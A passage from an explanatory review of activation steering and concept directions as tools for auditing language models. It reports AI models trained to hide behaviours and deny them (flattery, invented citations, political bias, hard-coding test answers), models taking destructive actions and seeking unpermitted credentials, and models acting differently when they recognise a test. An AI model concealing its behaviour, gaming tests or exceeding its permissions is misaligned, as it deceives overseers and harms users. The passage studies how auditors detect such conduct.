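After a successful intervention with adequate controls, an auditor can claim that adding this vector, at this layer and strength, changes this behaviour on similar texts. To claim that the model itself uses the direction, the auditor also needs to show that steering imitates something the model does when unsteered. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) recommends comparing the steering vector with the model's own activation for the target. For example, if polite texts and steered texts both produce polite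 replies but have very different hidden states, the vector may change the replies through a direction the model never uses on its own. The auditor can also remove the direction when the model is replying politely without steering. If the model doesn't use the direction, removing it should make little difference.

A failed attempt to steer is much weaker evidence, because success depends strongly on technical choices. When Wu and colleagues set the layer and strength by hand, only 25 per cent of concepts passed in the 4B and 14B Qwen3 models. When they used a larger set of concepts, choosing the settings on some and testing on the rest, 79 per cent passed in the 4B model and 75 per cent in the 14B. Increasing the strength raised the effect only up to a point, after which the push began to damage the model's output and the effect fell. If the failed vector came from a probe, a difference-in-means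 vector might still have worked.

A failed ablation can support a more definite claim if its interval is narrow. For Llama-3.1-8B, the interval rules out a reduction of more than 2 percentage points from a flip rate of 21.2 per cent, so removing that direction prevented at most about a tenth of the flips in that experiment. The model may still represent capitulation elsewhere, just as word embeddings kept most of their gender information after researchers removed the gender direction.

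## What have concept directions contributed to audits of language models?

Concept directions have mostly given auditors leads about what a model may be hiding or what may sway its decisions. Some leads have held up in ordinary behavioural tests, but their quality depends heavily on the vector. On one benchmark, steering towards honesty made an automated auditor worse at finding hidden behaviours. In a follow-up, a different honesty vector and steering method uncovered them in more than four out of five runs.

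A lead can be useful even if the direction behind it is poor, as long as the auditor can check it in another way. If steering makes a model say that it favours Russia, the auditor can ask the unsteered model about foreign policy and see whether its answers favour Russia. A tool whose leads are wrong nine times in ten may still be worth using if each check takes a minute. Other audits use the reading or the steered behaviour itself as evidence, for example when an auditor concludes from a probe that a model recognised a test. In those audits, errors in the direction become errors in the conclusion.

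### Models with planted secrets

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built *AuditBench*, a benchmark of models whose hidden behaviours are already known. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations about AI safety or subtly favouring Russia in policy discussions. Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from 40,000 invented documents describing it. They then trained every model not to confess to its behaviour, using supervised fine-tuning (SFT) for half of each group and a method called KTO for the other half. SFT only gives the model good replies to imitate, while KTO also penalises confessions.

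The auditor in these experiments is an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It chats with a model, then lists ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and it succeeds if another language model judges at least one guess correct. For each tool, Sheshadri and colleagues ran the auditor 16 times on each of the 56 models, a total of 896 runs.

Three of the tools are black-box, meaning they need no access to hidden states. Prefilling supplies the first words of the model's reply, user sampling has the model write the user's message, and text completion has it continue plain text. In the "scaffolded" version of each tool, a helper model writes up to 100 varied prompts at once so the agent doesn't have to.

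| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without scaffolding | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

For each audited model, the researchers computed the honesty vector from a single pair of replies, one honest and one deceptive, by taking the difference between their last-token hidden states at layer 40. The agent then saw a normal and a steered answer to every question it asked. Steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent spent its time on these false leads. The researchers had chosen the steering strength that most often produced strong evidence of the true behaviour in single answers from 12 development models, but a strength chosen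 this way can still make the agent's audits worse.

They also tried a second vector, which contrasts openings that tend to draw out a confession with harmless ones such as "I'd be happy to help with that." It was one of the two strongest tools that use hidden states, and it beat ordinary chat on 8 of the 14 behaviours. Even within the original benchmark, the choice of vector affected whether steering helped or did harm. None of the 13 set-ups steered with a random vector, so we can't tell whether the false confessions came from the honesty vector's content or from disturbing the model.

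An average over tools can hide such differences. On the document-trained models with SFT, the five tools that use hidden states averaged 46.9 per cent, against 40.2 per cent for chat alone. Honesty steering was 11 points below chat, at about 29 per cent, so the other four must have averaged about 51 per cent. On the models with KTO, the five tools averaged 3.5 points below chat for document-trained models and 3.8 points below for conversation-trained ones.

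One of the successes shows how auditors should use features as leads. Some models expressed scepticism of AI regulation, but only when a user discussed specific legislation. On the document-trained SFT version, the agent found this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks hidden states into thousands of learned directions, called features. Features about AI governance and criticism of government were active, so the agent questioned the model about AI policy until the bias appeared in its ordinary answers, which served as the final evidence. The features weren't essential, though, because scaffolded prefilling and scaffolded text completion each succeeded in 15 of 16 runs.

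The agent can also fail to follow up on a useful lead. In models that cheat on programming tasks by hard-coding the expected answers, the same tool found features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The agent then asked general questions about puzzles and coding, and missed the cheating.

### A different honesty vector

In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) gave the investigator agent another honesty tool. They wrote 50 scenarios in which a user asks the model about a specific mistake it has made, such as missing a security hole in a code review. They used two system prompts, one instructing the model to report truthfully and the other to deflect. They then trained a logistic regression probe on the hidden states of the model's own replies and used the probe's weights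 as the direction.

They also changed the steering method. The original tool adds the same vector at every token, while the new methods change only tokens whose readings are below the probe's cut-off. One method moves the reading to a fixed target, and the other reflects it across the cut-off. In the invented example below, the cut-off is 2 and the target is 5.

| Reading before steering | Fixed push of 4 | Move to target | Reflect |
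|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| 1.9 | 5.9 | 5 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 7 | 3 | 3 |

The next table compares the two honesty tools. The success rates cover only document-trained models. For these models, the agent without steering succeeded in 42 to 44 per cent of runs.

| | Original tool | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | one pair of replies | 50 scenarios |
| Source of the vector | each audited model | Llama before the hidden-behaviour training |
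| Layer | 40 | 26 |
| Hidden state | last token | average over the reply |
| Steering | every token, same push | only tokens below the cut-off |
| Success rate | 35–39% | 83–91% |

This table's rates for the original tool differ from the 29 per cent above, probably because they come from an earlier version of AuditBench. Sheshadri and colleagues later found faulty examples in the KTO training data, retrained the affected models and repeated all their experiments. The follow-up's advantage is large with either set of figures.

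Because so much changed at once, we can't tell which change mattered. Herbster and colleagues credit both the new examples and the new steering methods. Their results on MASK, which tests whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure, suggest that the steering method mattered less than the examples. Llama was honest in 53.6 per cent of cases without steering. With the new vector, this rose to 77.1 per cent using a fixed push, 81.2 per cent using the target method and 75.5 per cent using reflection. But MASK is a different task from AuditBench, so the most direct test would be to run AuditBench using the old vector with the new methods, and again using the new vector with a fixed push.

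The original 896 runs measured precisely how well one honesty vector worked, but one vector is too small a sample to judge honesty steering as a method. More runs with the same vector could not have fixed this, just as more test texts could not make up for the single framing in Noël's study of evaluation awareness. The follow-up tested a new vector, but again only one, so its success doesn't show that a typical honesty vector would work. A fair trial would build several vectors from different contrasts in advance and report how much their success rates vary.

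The follow-up also doesn't show that steering beats black-box tools. Scaffolded text completion found the hidden behaviour in 86.6 per cent of runs on document-trained models with SFT and 82.6 per cent on those with KTO, about as often as the new steering tool. Honesty steering may also work unusually well on these models, because they were trained on descriptions of their own behaviour and so can report it. The hardest models in the benchmark were trained on conversations and then with KTO. Herbster and colleagues don't report results for these models, and no tool in the original study beat chat on them by more than 2.1 points.

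The new steering was also very strong, with the target in the target method set 36 standard deviations above the average honest reading. Those standard deviations describe averages over whole replies, which probably vary less than single tokens, but the steered hidden states may still be unlike those of any honest reply. Many tokens in neutral text also fell below the cut-off, so the target method changed them too, and Llama's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell from 82.2 to 65.8 per cent.

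An auditor can accept such damage if steering is used only to find leads. But the benchmark doesn't measure very well how much bad leads hinder an audit, because it counts one right guess in ten as full success and every model in it has a hidden behaviour. An auditor also needs to know how often steering produces convincing confessions from a model without one.

### Gender and race in simulated decisions

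Auditors can also steer a model along the direction for a concept that should not affect a decision and measure whether the decision changes. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026) did this with gender and race in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*. This method measures decisions, whereas the audits of word embeddings mostly measured associations between words.

Their vectors resemble a difference in means, but each text counts more if the model's own next-word probabilities lean strongly towards one side, such as female or male. They also measure hidden states relative to the average for neutral texts. To steer a text, they first remove whatever signal it already has along the direction and then add a chosen amount:

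h′ = h − ρv̂ + λv, where ρ = (h − h₀) · v̂

Here h₀ is the neutral average, v is the scaled steering vector and v̂ is v rescaled to length 1. Suppose h is (6, 4), h₀ is (2, 0) and v is (3, 0). Then ρ is 4, and removing the existing signal gives (2, 4). Setting λ to 1 then gives (5, 4), while −1 gives (−1, 4).

Cyberey and colleagues try 11 values of λ from −1 to 1, fit a straight line to the model's outputs, and use its slope as the sensitivity score. If the predicted probability of bad credit is 46 per cent at λ = −1, 43 per cent at 0 and 40 per cent at 1, the slope is −3 points. A model passes the audit if its slope is close enough to zero, by a threshold the auditor has to choose. The score depends on the scale of the vector v, since doubling v in this example would double the slope. A sensitivity score of 5 points therefore isn't directly comparable with a 5-point difference between men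 and women.

Cyberey and colleagues tested general and specialised models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on simulated tasks. The models decided whether to convict a defendant based on one utterance and, in a separate task, chose between life and death sentences. They also rated 1,000 loan applicants, judged university applications and answered medical exam questions. For comparison, the researchers ran ordinary input-based tests, which change the text instead of the hidden states.

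Steering and input-based tests both found little bias in admissions and medicine, so steering doesn't find bias everywhere. The two methods differed most on convictions. In the table, a positive score means more convictions for Black defendants. The first input-based test compares utterances in African American Language and White Mainstream English, and the second states the defendant's race. One steering vector comes from similar dialect pairs, and the other from texts that people wrote either as themselves or from the perspective of another race.

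| Model | Input: dialect | Input: stated race | Dialect vector | Identity vector | Cosine between vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −1.41 | −14.44 | 3.21 | 2.69 | 0.84 |
| Ministral-8B | −0.29 | −7.78 | 6.61 | 6.39 | 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.88 | −6.35 | 2.25 | 1.75 | 0.70 |
| Saul-7B (legal) | 2.91 | −14.70 | 19.66 | 4.62 | 0.58 |

The dialect and identity vectors give the same sign for every model and similar scores for three of the four. Cyberey and colleagues conclude that steering is more robust than input-based testing. But Saul-7B's score falls from 19.66 with the dialect vector to 4.62 with the identity vector, probably because the two vectors come from different layers and have different scales. Saul is by far the most sensitive model when measured with the dialect vector, but Ministral ranks first with the identity vector.

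The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the input-based tests. Dialect and stated race are different cues, and a model may well react to them differently, so the tests' disagreement could be a real property of the model rather than measurement error. Comparing two wordings of the stated-race test would be closer to comparing two vectors for the same concept.

Agreement between the vectors also doesn't show which test is valid. Steering towards "Black" raises convictions in all four models, while stating that a defendant is Black lowers them in all four, by 6 to 15 points. The convictions data fit two explanations. Training against discrimination may have made the models lenient when someone mentions race, while associations with race still affect their decisions in other cases. Or steering may change the verdict through a mechanism that ordinary text doesn't activate.

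The evidence for gender in the loan task is better because Cyberey and colleagues also checked it by inserting first names from US birth records into the text without stating anyone's gender. In the table, negative scores mean the model rates women as lower credit risks. The last column uses only names that belong almost entirely to women or to men.

| Model | Gendered-language vector | Identity vector | Input: stated gender | Input: names |
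|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −5.11 | −4.82 | −0.69 | −4.26 |
| Ministral-8B | −2.36 | −0.93 | −1.16 | −2.94 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.17 | −1.78 | −1.30 | −0.91 |
| Fin-Llama3-8B (finance) | −3.66 | −2.15 | +1.10 | −1.84 |

For the finance model, the stated-gender test suggested a small bias against women, but both vectors suggested a bias in their favour, as did the test using names. For Llama, the vectors suggested an effect that barely appeared in the stated-gender test but did appear in the test using names. In both cases, the vectors provided a lead that a test with ordinary text then supported.

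The names are imperfect evidence, however. When Cyberey and colleagues included slightly less one-sided names, Llama's score shrank from −4.26 to −1.26. The most one-sided names may also suggest different ages or ethnicities than the others.

Cyberey and colleagues ran two further checks on the vector. The names' readings along the gender direction correlated at 0.70 to 0.82 with the share of people with each name who are female, so the direction does reflect gender to some extent. They also measured the shares of variation in credit ratings that came from other facts about the applicants, such as their credit history. Steering changed these shares by at most 0.01, while inserting names changed them by up to 0.07. Steering along gender therefore barely changed how much the main financial factors influenced the ratings, though this check doesn't show how a random vector of the same length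 would have affected the ratings.

### Emotions and destructive actions

Anthropic uses concept directions in the audits it publishes when it releases a model. For its April 2026 system card on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic studied destructive actions, such as deleting files that the user had not asked the model to delete. The researchers cut off real transcripts just before such an action and had an earlier version of the model continue them, with and without steering. They steered with many vectors for emotions and personality traits, and with features from a sparse autoencoder. According to *Emotion Probes*, an independent summary, the emotion vectors come from invented stories in which characters feel each emotion.

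Steering towards calm emotions ("peaceful", "relaxed") made the model deliberate less and act destructively more often. Steering towards frustration, paranoia, or traits such as "perfectionist" and "cautious" had the opposite effect. In transcripts without steering, readings for positive emotions were higher before destructive actions than before similar moments when the model stopped to think, while readings for negative emotions and careful traits were lower.

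This match between steering and reading makes it more plausible that the model uses these directions in ordinary work, but it doesn't show that the model feels calm. A direction estimated from stories about calm characters could also respond to a confident tone or an absence of problems. The card's section on destructive actions gives 95 per cent confidence intervals across scenarios, but doesn't report how similar the vectors would be if researchers estimated them again from other stories. Because there are many candidate vectors, some will appear to work by chance, so a second test on new transcripts would also be useful.

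Another experiment shows that steering results are easy to misread. In one transcript, the model searched for login credentials that it had no permission to use, and a feature for "unsafe and risky code" was active. Steering against this feature reduced the searching, as we would expect if the feature promoted it, and the model pursued the task by ordinary means. But steering towards the feature also reduced the searching, because the model often called the task unsafe and refused. In some other settings, moderate steering towards such features increased the bad behaviour and stronger steering reduced it. An auditor who tried only one strength could conclude either that the feature causes the behaviour or that it prevents it, depending on the strength.

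Anthropic suggests that these features represent both the action and disapproval of it. As support, it reports that the ten emotion vectors most similar to the risky-code feature all represent intense, negative emotions. But the overlap is small, since the top three ("hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged") have cosines of only 0.13 with the feature.

Further training can also change what a known direction detects or how it affects the model. Anthropic found that the effects of individual features often changed over the later stages of training, which made it hard to explain new misbehaviour by features that had become more active. In some cases a simple text search of the training data was more informative, because it found examples where very similar behaviour had been rewarded.

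### Reading and suppressing awareness of a test

Anthropic also wants to know whether its models behave well only because they recognise a test. For Mythos Preview, it used probes built from contrasting prompts and an activation verbalizer, which describes hidden states in ordinary language. After removing scenarios that openly mentioned evaluation, the researchers found no sign that the model was aware of being tested in 83.0 per cent of its turns. A further 9.4 per cent were ambiguous, and 7.6 per cent showed some form of awareness, usually without the model mentioning it.

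These percentages come from a grader that searched the verbalizer's descriptions for signs of awareness, so they don't measure how reliable the probes are. The percentages also have their own weaknesses. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an outside critique of a later card, argues that Anthropic underestimates evaluation awareness in that card, and that evaluators from the same model family as the audited model may agree because they share assumptions.

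Measuring a model's awareness of being evaluated doesn't show how it would behave without that awareness, so Anthropic also steers against it. Anthropic (2026) found that suppressing Claude Opus 4.6's representations of being evaluated modestly increased some misbehaviour, particularly cooperation with harmful instructions and misuse. Other evaluations changed little. These results come from the model's February system card, as quoted in thezvi's blog post *Claude Opus 4.6*.

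The simplest conclusion is that the model would help with misuse somewhat more often in real use than in tests. But Anthropic also suggests that noticing signs of a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case suppressing the direction removes a defence that would also work in real use. Anthropic adds that steering made the model mention less often that it was being tested, but may have reduced its unspoken awareness much less. If so, the small change in behaviour could underestimate the effect of removing awareness completely.

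The steered behaviour is the main evidence here, because an auditor cannot ask the model to forget that it is in a test and then check whether it has. The strength of that evidence depends heavily on whether the direction captures awareness of being tested or something that accompanies it, such as suspicion of the user. An auditor could repeat the experiment with directions derived from several framings and with random vectors as a control. They could also compare the steered model's rate of misuse with the rate in real conversations, where these are available.

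Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that steering against awareness of being graded changes how Mythos 5 communicates in coding tasks. Its executive summary also states that, according to interpretability analyses, the model is aware that some of its reckless actions are transgressive while it carries them out. The actions are visible in the model's behaviour, but the claim about awareness depends on these analyses, and the summary gives no figure for their reliability.

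In the summary of its Claude Sonnet 5 card, Anthropic writes that the model's internal representations "appear largely able to distinguish evaluations from real usage", but it doesn't quantify "largely". Good separation is a reason to look for changes in behaviour between tests and real use, though Noël's content-free directions showed that it doesn't prove awareness. Anthropic reports finding only modest changes so far.
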